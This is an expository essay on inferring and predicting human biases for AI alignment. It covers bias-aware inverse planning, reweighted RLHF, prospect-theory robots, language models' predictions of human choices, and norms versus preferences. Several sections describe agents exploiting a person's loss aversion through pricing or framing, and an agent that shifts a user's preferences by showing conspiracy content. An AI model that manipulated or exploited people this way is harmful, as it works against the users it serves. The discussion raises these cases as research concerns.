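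### Errors that lean one way

The Boltzmann-rational model treats all mistakes as random, so it never predicts that a person choosing between two options will pick the worse one more than half the time, although a biased person may do so almost every time.

Suppose an agent values Ada's bet in money, so that accepting is worth 5 more than refusing. The model's probability that she refuses is 1/(1 + e^(5β)), which is 50 percent at β = 0 and lower for any higher β. If she refuses 95 of 100 such bets, the best fit is β = 0, and the agent concludes that her choices are random and are no evidence of what she wants. If it instead keeps β at 1 and adjusts the values, it concludes that refusing is worth about 2.9 more to her than accepting. It has then mistaken her bias for a preference, and further refusals would make it more confident in that conclusion.

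Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known goals and various biases, including short-sightedness, over-optimism and loss aversion, and tested how well an agent could infer the goals from their behaviour. When the agent assumed that a biased person's errors were random, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. An agent that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength could still do better than one that assumed random errors.

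Chan and colleagues found that some biases made a person's goals easier to infer than a rational person's, if the agent had the right model of the bias. In one of their driving examples, a far-sighted driver behaves the same way whether or not she likes high speeds, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake too early, which reveals her preference. Loss aversion was the only bias that never made goals easier to infer in the randomly generated test environments. Because Chan and colleagues simulated all the people, their results show what an agent could learn if it had a good model of a bias, but not whether anybody has such a model.

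Ghosal and colleagues are more positive about the simple model. They found that an agent learns more from biased people when it fits β to their behaviour than when it uses a default value. The two findings are compatible. A lower β limits the harm by making the agent rely less on a biased person's choices, but it doesn't indicate the direction of the bias.

### Putting the bias into the model

Evans and colleagues describe the bias explicitly. Their simulated people walk around a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. They multiply the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience. If k = 1 and each step is a day, a person prefers 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow, which is worth only 55 to her. But she prefers 110 dollars in 31 days (worth 3.44) to 100 dollars in 30 days (worth 3.23), until day 30,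 when she prefers the 100 dollars.

Alice sets off on the shortest route to the café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Her choices make sense if she prefers the café but didn't foresee the temptation. They make little sense if she has no biases, because she would have kept walking if she wanted the café, and if she wanted a donut, another branch of the donut shop was closer to where she started. Beth has the same tastes but knows her weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

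The algorithm works out what Alice wants in four steps:

1. It lists many possible people, who differ in how much they like each place, what they believe about it, how impatient they are, whether they foresee their own lapses and how random their choices are.
2. It calculates how likely each of these people would be to take Alice's route.
3. It multiplies that likelihood by how plausible the person was to begin with.
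4. It rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose there are only two possible explanations for Alice's route, and both start out equally plausible. An impatient café lover would take the route 30 percent of the time, and a somewhat erratic donut lover would take it 10 percent of the time. After seeing the route, the algorithm gives a probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 percent, that Alice is the impatient café lover.

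The algorithm treats false beliefs in the same way. If the noodle shop is closed, another explanation for Beth's long route is that she wanted noodles and didn't know about the closure. The algorithm keeps both explanations, and gives this one more weight the more likely it is that Beth believed the shop was open.

In one test, a person ate at the donut shop twice and at the café once. The algorithm gave a 59 percent probability that the person preferred the café, because one of the three routes looked like an effort to avoid temptation. A version that did not account for present bias inferred a preference for donuts. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three routes to 50 people, 54 percent said that the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is hard to distinguish from an even split. The test also compares the algorithm only with human guesses,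 because the person in the routes had no real preferences.

This method requires a designer to know which biases to include. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, warn that any list of known biases may omit important ones and so lead to wrong inferences. The designer must also decide what counts as a bias. Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, quotes Evans on someone who promised to clean the house but goes to a party instead. The choice could be a lapse, or it could show that the person values living for the moment. A section below explains later proofs that behaviour alone cannot settle such cases.

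### Giving suspect choices less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, avoid modelling each bias. They keep the Boltzmann-rational formula but give every choice its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the probability that a bias influenced the rater's choice. Then

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. For their larger dataset, Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and θ = 0.40, which gives:

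| Estimated chance of bias (D) | β |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 |
| 0.3 | 0.953 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.047 |
| 0.7 | 0.0001 |

Their main example is a problem by Tversky and Kahneman about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cared about discrimination as a student. Most people say that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That answer cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

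Suppose three raters make this mistake and one answers correctly, and the judge gives each mistake a D of 0.5 and the correct answer a D of 0.3. At the start of training, each choice shifts the reward model towards the chosen answer in proportion to that choice's β. The three mistakes have a combined weight of 3 × 0.047 = 0.14 and the correct answer has a weight of 0.95, so the reward model shifts towards the correct answer. With any fixed β, all four choices would have the same weight, and the mistakes would outweigh the correct answer by three to one.

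The judge has to assess the rater's answer as well as the question, because someone with statistical training may answer the Linda problem correctly, and that answer is worth keeping. When Horter and colleagues based β only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, the benefit disappeared.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The BRU dataset has 205 questions on eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy, and they kept 21 of these for testing. After they removed questions on stereotyping, the CogBias dataset had about 29,000 questions on 29 biases, with 2,900 for testing. They reduced each question to two options, one correct and one biased. They used no human raters and generated the labels themselves. In the main experiments, they marked the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one.

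They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a small language model. On CogBias, the original model chose the correct answer 42.4 percent of the time. The results after fine-tuning depended on the share of biased labels:

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
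| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased labels outnumbered correct ones three to one, ordinary training produced a model that almost always gave the biased answer. Other fixed or random values of β did no better. The adjusted method also improved a second model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8 to 60.0 percent. It did not significantly change Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness.

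With only two options, however, guessing would score about 50 percent. The adjusted method scored well above that on CogBias with three biased labels for each correct one, but only slightly above it with five. On BRU it reached 49.2 percent, far better than the 9 to 10 percent from ordinary training but no better than guessing. Its 8.3-point lead over the original model on BRU was not statistically significant with 21 test questions.

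The method also depends on the judge's accuracy. On CogBias, the judge was a small language model that picked out the more biased of two answers 82.2 percent of the time. It reached that level after Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types it got backwards, then reversed its scores for those types. Fine-tuning with adjusted β beat ordinary training by over 80 points on the 21 types of bias where the judge was more than 85 percent accurate, but by at most 1 point on the four types where it was less than 55 percent accurate.

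Even a perfect judge could only make the reward model ignore a choice. If every rater made the same mistake, the method would discard all their answers and leave the reward model nothing to learn from.

### Questions without a right answer

The Linda problem has a right answer that anyone can check, but no fact makes it wrong for Ada to refuse the coin toss, or for someone to reject 20 out of 100 because the split is unfair. If a judge treated loss aversion as a bias and gave Ada's refusal a D of 0.7, the refusal's β would be 0.0001. Training would then almost ignore her choice, and the judge's attitude to risk would replace hers.

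The tests by Horter and colleagues don't show how the method would perform in such cases. They scored the models against answers that the datasets marked as correct or least biased, and used such answers to tune the formula and correct the judge. They acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. That is a good defence for the Linda problem, but the experiments on loss aversion show that many people weigh losses more heavily, not that they are wrong to do so.

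A better reply is to let the person decide which of her tendencies are errors. Harsanyi takes this approach to drug addiction. If an addict thinks carefully about the facts, decides to quit and seeks medical help, then quitting is his real preference, even if he seldom resists the drug. If he decides after equally careful thought that he is better off continuing, then continuing is his real preference, whatever others think of addiction.

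An agent could treat Ada's bet in the same way. It could tell her that 100 such tosses would earn her 500 on average, with about a 31 percent chance of an overall loss. If she then says that she has been letting her nerves decide and wants the agent to take these bets, it should take them and give her earlier refusals less weight. If she understands all this and still dislikes the bet, the agent should respect her refusal as an informed preference. Likewise, someone who knows that rejecting an unfair offer will cost her 20, and would reject it again after calming down, has a taste for fairness that the agent shouldn't correct. Loss aversion could then be an error in one person and a preference in another, and the judge would have to recognise which choices each person has disowned.

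This answers the charge that the agent imposes its own values, but it assumes that Ada's reflection is more trustworthy than her first reaction. Railton admits that giving people the information they need to idealise their wishes may change those wishes. The agent also frames the bet by describing it. Ada might accept the bet after reading about 100 tosses but refuse it after reading about one, and more reflection might not tell her which answer to trust.

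## The view that agents should predict human biases without sharing them

An agent that only needs to predict what Ada will do doesn't have to decide whether her refusal is an error. On this view, the agent keeps its own goal and its own way of valuing gambles, and treats loss aversion, framing effects and anger as facts about the people around it. It needs an accurate model of how people behave and must choose well given that model's predictions.

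### Best response

Suppose the agent can take an action a, and the person can then take one of several actions h₁ to hₙ. The human model supplies P(h | a), the probability of each human action if the agent does a. The agent's own utility is u(a, h). Its best response is the action with the highest value of

EU(a) = P(h₁ | a)u(a, h₁) + … + P(hₙ | a)u(a, hₙ)

If the agent and the person act at the same moment, the person can't react to a, so P(h | a) equals P(h). In a longer interaction, the agent chooses a whole policy in the same way. An agent that follows the formula maximizes expected utility, but the person doesn't have to.

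Suppose a venture has the same odds and payoffs as Ada's bet and goes ahead only if both partners sign. Preparing it costs the agent 2, and the agent earns 5 on average if Ada signs. If she signs with probability p, preparing is worth 5p − 2 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent should prepare only if p is above 0.4. If the agent assumes that Ada maximises expected value, it will estimate that p is close to 1 and that preparing is worth about 3. If p is really 0.05, the agent loses 1.75 on average each time it prepares.

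An agent with a good model of Ada can also find better terms. It could offer her a second contract alongside the first, paying her a fixed 2 in exchange for her winnings and losses. According to the prospect-theory formula, she prefers a sure 2 both to the bet and to walking away. If she accepts, the agent collects an average of 5 from its own share and 5 from hers, and pays her 2, so it earns 8 on average before the cost of preparing. An agent that modelled her as an expected-value maximiser would not expect her to swap a bet worth 5 for a payment of 2.

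The model has to cover more than loss aversion, though. A payment of 2 from a joint average gain of 10 resembles the offers that responders in the ultimatum game often reject. An agent that accounted for Ada's loss aversion but not her dislike of unfair splits might lose the deal.

### Robots that expected caution

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) gave an early demonstration with two models of human choice. The first was the Boltzmann-rational model. The second used the same formula but replaced each option's average payoff with its value under prospect theory, so unlike the first, it can predict that most people will choose the option that pays less on average.

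In the first study, 30 online participants imagined that they were returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Accelerating would lead to a $500 ticket if the light turned red, and stopping would lead to a fine for returning the car late. The chance of a red light was either 5 or 95 percent. Most participants stopped in every condition, although accelerating was the better choice on average when the chance was 5 percent. The two models predicted behaviour about equally well at 95 percent, but the prospect-theory model was much more accurate at 5 percent. This difference matters for an autonomous car waiting to turn left across the driver's path.

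The participants were not simply careless. When one option was far better than the other, they chose it in 93 percent of trials.

The second task was to stack cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80 percent of the time, so it was worth 0.2 × 105 = 21 points on average. Most of the 50 participants in an online version chose the stable tower, giving up only one point on average.

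Ten people then built towers with the real arm and built the stable one in 75 percent of trials. When the arm used the Boltzmann-rational model, it reached for cups that suited the unstable tower and often got in the person's way. With the prospect-theory model, the person and the arm finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Participants also felt they worked more efficiently with this version, although their preference for it fell just short of statistical significance.

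The robot arm predicted which tower the person would build and then maximised its own reward, without becoming cautious itself. Kwon and colleagues stress that this differs from making a robot always act cautiously.

The evidence for better teamwork comes from only ten people, six of whom had used the robot before. The evidence for better prediction comes from more people, but Kwon and colleagues scored each model on the same choices they had fitted it to. This favours the prospect-theory model, which has more parameters to adjust. The robot was also given every payoff and probability, and the participants made single decisions, whereas a driver makes a long series of them.

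Prospect theory's predictions also depend on the reference point people use. With Tversky and Kahneman's standard parameters and a reference point of zero, the unstable tower has a felt value of about 15.7 and the stable one about 14.0. The theory then predicts that people will gamble, because it gives extra weight to a 20 percent chance of a gain. If people instead treat the sure 20 points as their reference point, the unstable tower offers a small chance of gaining 85 points and a large chance of losing 20. Its felt value is then about −8, so the theory predicts that people will choose the stable tower, as most did. A designer has to learn details such as the reference point from people's behaviour.

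### Language models that predicted too much rationality

Few designers can run a study for every decision their agent might face. A language model could substitute for the missing studies, because it has learned from a vast amount of writing by and about people and can make a prediction about any situation that can be described in words.

Liu, Geng and colleagues tested such predictions in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), using choices13k, a dataset of about 13,000 problems in which people choose between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. The researchers used 9,831 of the problems and asked language models to predict a participant's choice, to estimate the share of participants who would choose each gamble, or to make the choice themselves. The results were similar in all three tasks.

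The table below shows results for the first task when the models reasoned step by step before answering. The first column of numbers gives the correlation between a model's predictions and people's choices, where 1 is a perfect match. The second gives the correlation between the model's predictions and a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff.

| | Match with people's choices | Match with the higher average payoff |
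|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

GPT-4o's predictions of people's choices followed expected value almost perfectly, while people's real choices followed it only loosely. A model like this would predict that Ada accepts her bet. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

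Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier and matched both people's choices and expected value less well. GPT-4-Turbo's answers were consistent with it sometimes ignoring the probabilities altogether. But for three of the four models that Liu and colleagues tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, the reasoning increased the average squared error, even though it improved the correlation with people's choices.

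This is probably because the models became too certain. In a check on 1,000 problems, models that reasoned before answering gave the same answer to a problem every time. If 60 percent of people choose gamble A, a prediction of 100 percent has a squared error of 0.16, while a prediction of 50 percent has an error of 0.01.

False certainty is dangerous for an agent that plays a best response to its predictions. Suppose a car gains 5 by turning left at once but loses 1,000 if an oncoming driver accelerates. If p is the chance that the driver accelerates, turning is worth 5(1 − p) − 1,000p on average, so the car should turn only if p is below about 0.5 percent. If the true chance is 1 percent, a model that always predicts the driver will stop is right 99 times out of 100, but a car that acts on its predictions loses about 5 per turn on average.

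People may fail to notice that a model overestimates their rationality, because they overestimate one another's. Liu and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Jern and colleagues (2017), in which participants saw 47 choices that another person had made between bundles of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each showed a liking for a particular sweet. For example, someone who takes sweet X over A and B together seems to like X more than someone who takes X over A alone. Participants' rankings correlated at 0.98 with a formula's rankings that treated the chooser as rational. GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.97 with the participants' rankings, and at 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the sweets.

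Liu and colleagues conclude that language models' predictions match how people expect others to act better than they match how people actually act. They propose that designers treat matching expectations and matching behavior as separate aims, and train a different model for each. An agent that plays a best response needs a model of how people act. But assuming rationality may be reasonable in the task with sweets, because nobody has to weigh a risk. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would mispredict Ada's choice as badly as GPT-4o would.

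### Newer models and a guessing game

The later paper *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared people's choices in several series of lotteries with simulations by GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model. Both models chose more cautiously than the people did, though o1-mini came closer. Their simulations were also less accurate in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language. GPT-4o made people look too cautious in this study but too willing to follow expected value in the earlier one, so a designer could not fix both errors by shifting every prediction in the same direction.

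A guessing game tests prediction more directly. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 67, and no careful player guesses higher. If nobody guesses above 67, the target can't exceed 44, and so on down towards 0. Perfectly rational players who expect the same of each other all choose 0, or close to it. But in experiments that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, the average guess was 36.7, so a player who chose 0 would have been far from the target.

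In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five language models play 16 versions of this game, 50 times each, against opponents described in the prompt. The table compares the models' average guesses with those of Nagel's participants. The second row gives the guess that would have hit the target exactly in a group of 18 if the other 17 players had guessed as Nagel's participants did on average.

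| | Target is 2/3 of the average | Target is 1/2 of the average |
|---|---|---|
| People | 36.7 | 27.1 |
| Guess that would hit the target | 24.0 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 9.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Alekseenko and colleagues emphasise that the models guessed lower than people and so were poor stand-ins for them. If an agent's goal is to win, however, guessing lower than people is correct. In both games, every model except Llama 4 Maverick came closer to the target than the average person did. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 almost hit the target and the two GPT-4o models guessed too high. In the other, the GPT-4o models almost hit it and Claude Sonnet 4 guessed too low. Only Llama 4 Maverick played as if its opponents were almost perfectly rational.

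The models also adjusted their guesses to their opponents. When the target was half the average, Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 5.4 on average against people who scored high on a test of reflective thinking, and 21.0 against people who scored low. In a three-player version, it guessed 25.4 against angry opponents and 9.8 against people who were neither angry nor sad. This fits an earlier experiment in which angry people reasoned fewer steps ahead. Sadness made little difference to people in that experiment, but four of the five models guessed higher against sad opponents too.

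These results are more encouraging than those of Liu and colleagues, but they are not a clean test of prediction. The prompt told each model that it had the same skills and education as its opponents, so its guesses may reflect role-playing as well as prediction. The prompt also didn't mention a prize.

In the two-player version of the game, the lower number always wins, so an agent that chooses 0 can never lose and doesn't need to predict what a person will choose. Only 10 percent of students in an earlier experiment chose 0, and none of the 500 explanations the models gave for this version included the reason 0 is always safe.

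In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), Collins, Zhang and colleagues found a case where a stronger model was worse at matching people's judgments. More than 450 people judged 121 new variants of tic-tac-toe and similar games, estimating how likely each side was to win if both played reasonably. Language models answered the same questions. For 78 of the games, the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play. On a scale from −1 (the first player loses) to 1 (the first player wins), people's estimates fell within 0.5 of that result 69 percent of the time. The figure was 83 percent for OpenAI's o3 and 88 percent for its successor, GPT-5.

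From GPT-4 to o3, the estimates of OpenAI's models moved closer both to perfect play and to people's estimates. GPT-5's estimates were closer still to perfect play but further from people's. When Collins and colleagues asked for optimal instead of reasonable play, o3's estimates became about as close to perfect play as GPT-5's, while GPT-5's barely improved. They conclude that GPT-5 has difficulty giving the less-than-rational estimates that people give.

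The study had no human players, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 could predict a novice's moves. The prompt also specified "reasonable" play, and one that described novices in detail might have worked better. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and may do better or worse. But the study does show that a designer can't assume a more capable model will predict people more accurately.

Another difficulty is that people may change their behaviour when they know they are dealing with a machine. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that more people chose 0 in the guessing game against language models than against other people. Most of them said they expected the models to reason their way to 0, and others expected the models to cooperate. People with strong strategic reasoning were especially likely to choose 0. An agent that had learned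 to predict people only from games between people would therefore expect guesses that were too high.

### Training on people's choices

People's choices can be predictable even when general-purpose language models predict them poorly. Liu and colleagues point out that Peterson and colleagues (2021) had already captured the choices13k data with fairly simple machine-learning models trained on those choices. A language model that other researchers trained on the same data did about as well.

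Centaur extends this approach to many kinds of decisions. Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written in ordinary language. According to the preprint, *Centaur* (2024), the collection contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The researchers kept most of the original model unchanged and trained small additional components called low-rank adapters.

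Centaur predicted people's choices better than the original Llama model and existing psychological models across a range of tasks. It also did well with participants whose data it had not seen, familiar experiments with a new story or structure, and tasks from new domains. Such generalization matters for an agent that will meet situations nobody has studied.

Centaur's workings are hard to interpret, as *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) notes, but researchers can use its predictions to improve a simpler model. Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing yes-or-no ratings from four experts of differing reliability:

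1. They asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain the choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and let the most reliable expert break ties.
2. They turned this rule into a formula and compared it with Centaur on a standard score where lower is better. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.
3. They looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted. In these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it.
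4. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted mix of counting ratings and trusting the better expert. The new formula scored 71.7, about as good as Centaur, and a person can read it.

Critics object mainly to what Binz and colleagues infer from such results, namely that Centaur is a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) grants that Centaur performs remarkably well, but raises theoretical concerns about it as a candidate for such a theory, which would have to do more than reproduce what people do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), which is about the limits of prediction as explanation, cites an earlier critique that calls Centaur "a model without a theory".

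An agent that plays a best response needs only the probabilities of a person's choices, so it could use Centaur even if the critics are right. But an explanation of those choices helps a designer judge when a prediction will fail. Prospect theory indicates that Ada's choice will change if her reference point does. By contrast, if Centaur predicts that she will refuse, the designer has to test whether the prediction holds in a new setting.

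Centaur is also of little use for predicting Ada's decisions in particular, because Psych-101 contains little information about participants' ages, personalities or circumstances. Most of the participants come from rich Western countries. Binz and colleagues list economic games among the areas they still want to add, so there is little data on bargaining and other situations where people respond to each other.

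An agent that knows only the average can earn much less than one that can tell customers apart. Suppose half of all customers would always sign the venture and half never would. An agent that knows only this puts p at 0.5 for everyone, prepares for everyone and earns 5 × 0.5 − 2 = 0.5 per customer. An agent that can tell the two groups apart prepares only for those who will sign and earns 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 per customer. But it needs data on each person to do this, and that data also makes people easier to take advantage of.

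### A model of biases as a tool for exploitation

An agent that can predict Ada's mistakes can also profit from them. If a trader charges her 21, about the most she would pay, to take over her bet, which is worth 5 on average, the trader makes 26 on average and Ada loses the same amount. The trader and the helpful partner use the same definition of best response but have different payoffs.

Partners can exploit Ada too. In the formula for best response, the agent's action includes how it words an offer, and P(h | a) includes the effect of that wording. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) cites the finding from nudge theory that small changes in how people encounter their options can steer them predictably without removing any option. Suppose that describing 100 ventures at once raises Ada's chance of signing from 5 to 60 percent. Preparing is then worth 5 × 0.6 − 2 = 1 to the agent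 instead of −1.75, so its best response is to use that description whether or not it helps her decide well. Collins and colleagues raise a similar worry that a model that predicts what people find engaging could help designers make addictive games.

One reply is that an agent that can't predict people also harms them. Kwon's robot got in people's way when it expected them to gamble, and a car that misjudges an oncoming driver may cause a crash. Traders could still get good models of people if helpful agents went without them, since simple models trained on past choices already predict well how people gamble. Ada's own delegate could use such a model to protect her, by recognising that the offer to take over her bet for 21 depends on her dread of losses.

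This defends having the model but not every use of it. A designer could go further and make the agent value Ada's interests as well as its own, so that it no longer gains by taking her money. But the designer must then decide how to measure her interests. The trader's offer costs her 26 on average in money, but if the measure is felt value, any price below 21 leaves her better off because she is so relieved to be rid of the bet. An agent that cared about how Ada felt could therefore sell her that relief for 20 and treat the sale as helping her. To rule this out, the designer has to judge whether her dread is a mistake, a judgment that seemed unnecessary when the agent only had to predict her choices.

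The designer could instead limit what the agent does with its predictions. The agent might be allowed to use them to decide whether to prepare a venture or yield to a driver, but not to set a price or word an offer. This would stop the trader from charging Ada more because she is afraid. It might also stop the partner from offering to take on her risk and pay her a fixed 2. The partner would profit from the same fear, but Ada would be better off than if the venture fell through. The right limit depends on which uses of her fear Ada would accept.

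## The view that agents should follow agreed norms instead of inferred preferences

A limit on how an agent may use Ada's fear is a norm, a standard of conduct that people set for the agent. Some researchers would make such norms the main target of alignment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that aligning an agent means getting it to learn and satisfy people's preferences. If they are right, an agent doesn't have to choose between copying Ada's refusal and correcting it, because it isn't meant to satisfy her preference about the coin toss.

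### From preferences to standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from the claim that people build preferences out of their values and reasons when a choice comes up. In their model, a person evaluates the options by each value that matters to her, weighs the values against each other if she can, and then decides. Ada might value both a growing bank balance and a good night's sleep. The coin toss is good for her balance but bad for her sleep, and this week sleep matters more to her. An agent that records only that she dislikes bets doesn't have her reasons, so it can't infer what she would want when her sleep isn't at stake.

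People sometimes can't weigh two options against each other. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may have no preference between the two and still not be indifferent. If they were indifferent, an extra 100 dollars would persuade them to move, but it might not. A utility function can't represent this, because it would have to give the two options equal numbers, and then any small improvement to one would make that option preferred.

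Defenders of expected utility theory reply that incomplete preferences are irrational because they leave people open to exploitation. Suppose a person can't rank staying against moving. She trades staying for moving, since she doesn't prefer to stay. She then trades moving for staying with 100 dollars less, since she doesn't prefer moving to that either. She is back where she began, but 100 dollars poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing Thornley and Petersen, answer that she can avoid the loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule she refuses the second trade, so she keeps her money even though her preferences are incomplete and she maximises no utility function.

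This is a defence of gaps in Ada's preferences, but not of all her biases. Someone who ranks the two disease programmes differently depending on the wording has two conflicting rankings, which is a different problem from having no ranking.

Expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences deserve to be satisfied. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an agent should meet standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant admits when it is unsure what a person wants, leaves hard choices to her, and puts her values ahead of a passing request. It also avoids manipulating her and refuses to harm others for her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers of language models already work partly in this way. Raters usually judge which answer is more helpful or truthful, so developers learn more about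 what makes a good assistant than about what the raters would enjoy.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) reaches a similar position for different reasons. He argues that how people act doesn't settle how an agent ought to act, because people can be mistaken, and that a designer whose agent learns values from data must still decide whose data to use. He therefore looks for fair ways to choose principles when people disagree about morality.

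### A rule for Ada's agent

Suppose Ada gives her agent a rule that it must never take a kind of bet she hasn't authorised and must ask her before taking any bet that could lose more than 50. If it can't reach her, it declines the bet.

The agent then turns down the original toss, which could lose 100. An agent that copied Ada would do the same, but it would probably also refuse a toss that wins 55 or loses 50, as she would herself. The agent that follows the agreed rule takes this smaller toss if she has authorised small coin tosses. The rule also means that she forgoes 5 on average each time somebody offers the larger toss while she is away.

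Her bias can still affect the rule. She may choose a low limit on an anxious day, or accept 50 because it was the suggested value on the form. But she makes this decision once, she can check how much she would have earned with other limits, and she can change her mind later.

### Several people at once

Norms have a further advantage when one choice affects several people. Suppose Ada and two friends pool their money, and their agent can stake it on a toss that gives each of them the payoffs of Ada's bet. The toss has a felt value of about −32 for Ada and, let us suppose, +20 for each of her friends, who mind losses less. An agent that adds up the felt values gets +8 and accepts. If Ada's dread were 10 points stronger, the total would be −2 and the agent would refuse. The decision depends on comparing how strongly different people feel, which nobody knows how to do reliably, and each friend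 has a reason to exaggerate.

A rule that the agent bets shared money only when all three friends agree needs no such comparison, but it gives the most cautious friend a veto. If the others object, the three could instead agree that anyone may keep their own share out of a bet.

People on a road can't negotiate with each other as they go. If a car follows the traffic rules, an impatient driver and a nervous cyclist can both rely on those rules, whatever their attitudes to risk. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that learning a limited set of rules takes less information than inferring everyone's preferences.

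People can also set different rules for the same agent. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes SocialBot, which lets users state their privacy rules in ordinary language. One user, Karli, tells SocialBot that it must share her likes about AI. When another user asks what Karli likes, SocialBot applies her current rules.

### When the agent changes what people want

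Standard training methods fit a model to preferences that developers collected at one time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the model keeps optimising for those preferences while its users change. Idealised preferences help when people change their minds because they have learned something, but they give less guidance when people's values change for other reasons, which may include the agent's own influence.

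Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the danger with an agent that can, at each step, either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob objects at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But it also turns him into a believer, and each later exposure scores +100. An agent that maximises the total score, judging each step by Bob's preferences at the time, will expose him whenever the interaction lasts more than two steps. An agent that follows his initial preferences will leave him alone, but if he had started out as a believer, it would show him conspiracy theories indefinitely.

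Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for such cases. Each either permits influence that people may not want or is so cautious that, in many settings, it allows the agent only to do nothing. The scores alone can't show which influence is acceptable, since the same scores could describe someone who hates running until they take it up.

However Ada's agent reports her losses, it may change how she feels about them. Alerts after every loss may make her dread losses more, while seeing only yearly totals may make her dread them less. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that agents will influence people and ask how to govern that influence. They start from three claims: preferences have layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values; preferences change over time; and people form them partly through interaction, including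 with AI systems.

In their proposal, the agent tries to improve a person's well-being, but only in ways that stay within five limits:

- It shouldn't bring her layers of preference into serious or lasting conflict, for example by feeding a want that undermines her values.
- Looking back at the end, she should endorse what happened.
- Her preferences shouldn't move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
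- Her factual beliefs shouldn't become less accurate on average.
- When the agent is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The third limit works like a budget. Suppose Ada's loss aversion, λ, would stay at 2.25 without the agent, but the alerts would raise it to 2.35, 2.45 and 2.55 over three months. The gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 add up to 0.6. If the budget is 0.5, the agent is not allowed to send the alerts. A second cap applies to the gap at any one time.

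In practice, designers would have to set rules for the wording and layout of an agent's messages as well as for its actions. They would also have to measure how users' preferences shift over long periods, perhaps by comparing them with the preferences of people who use a plainer version. Kanwal and Tran want stricter requirements for persistent, personalised systems than for those that influence users only briefly.

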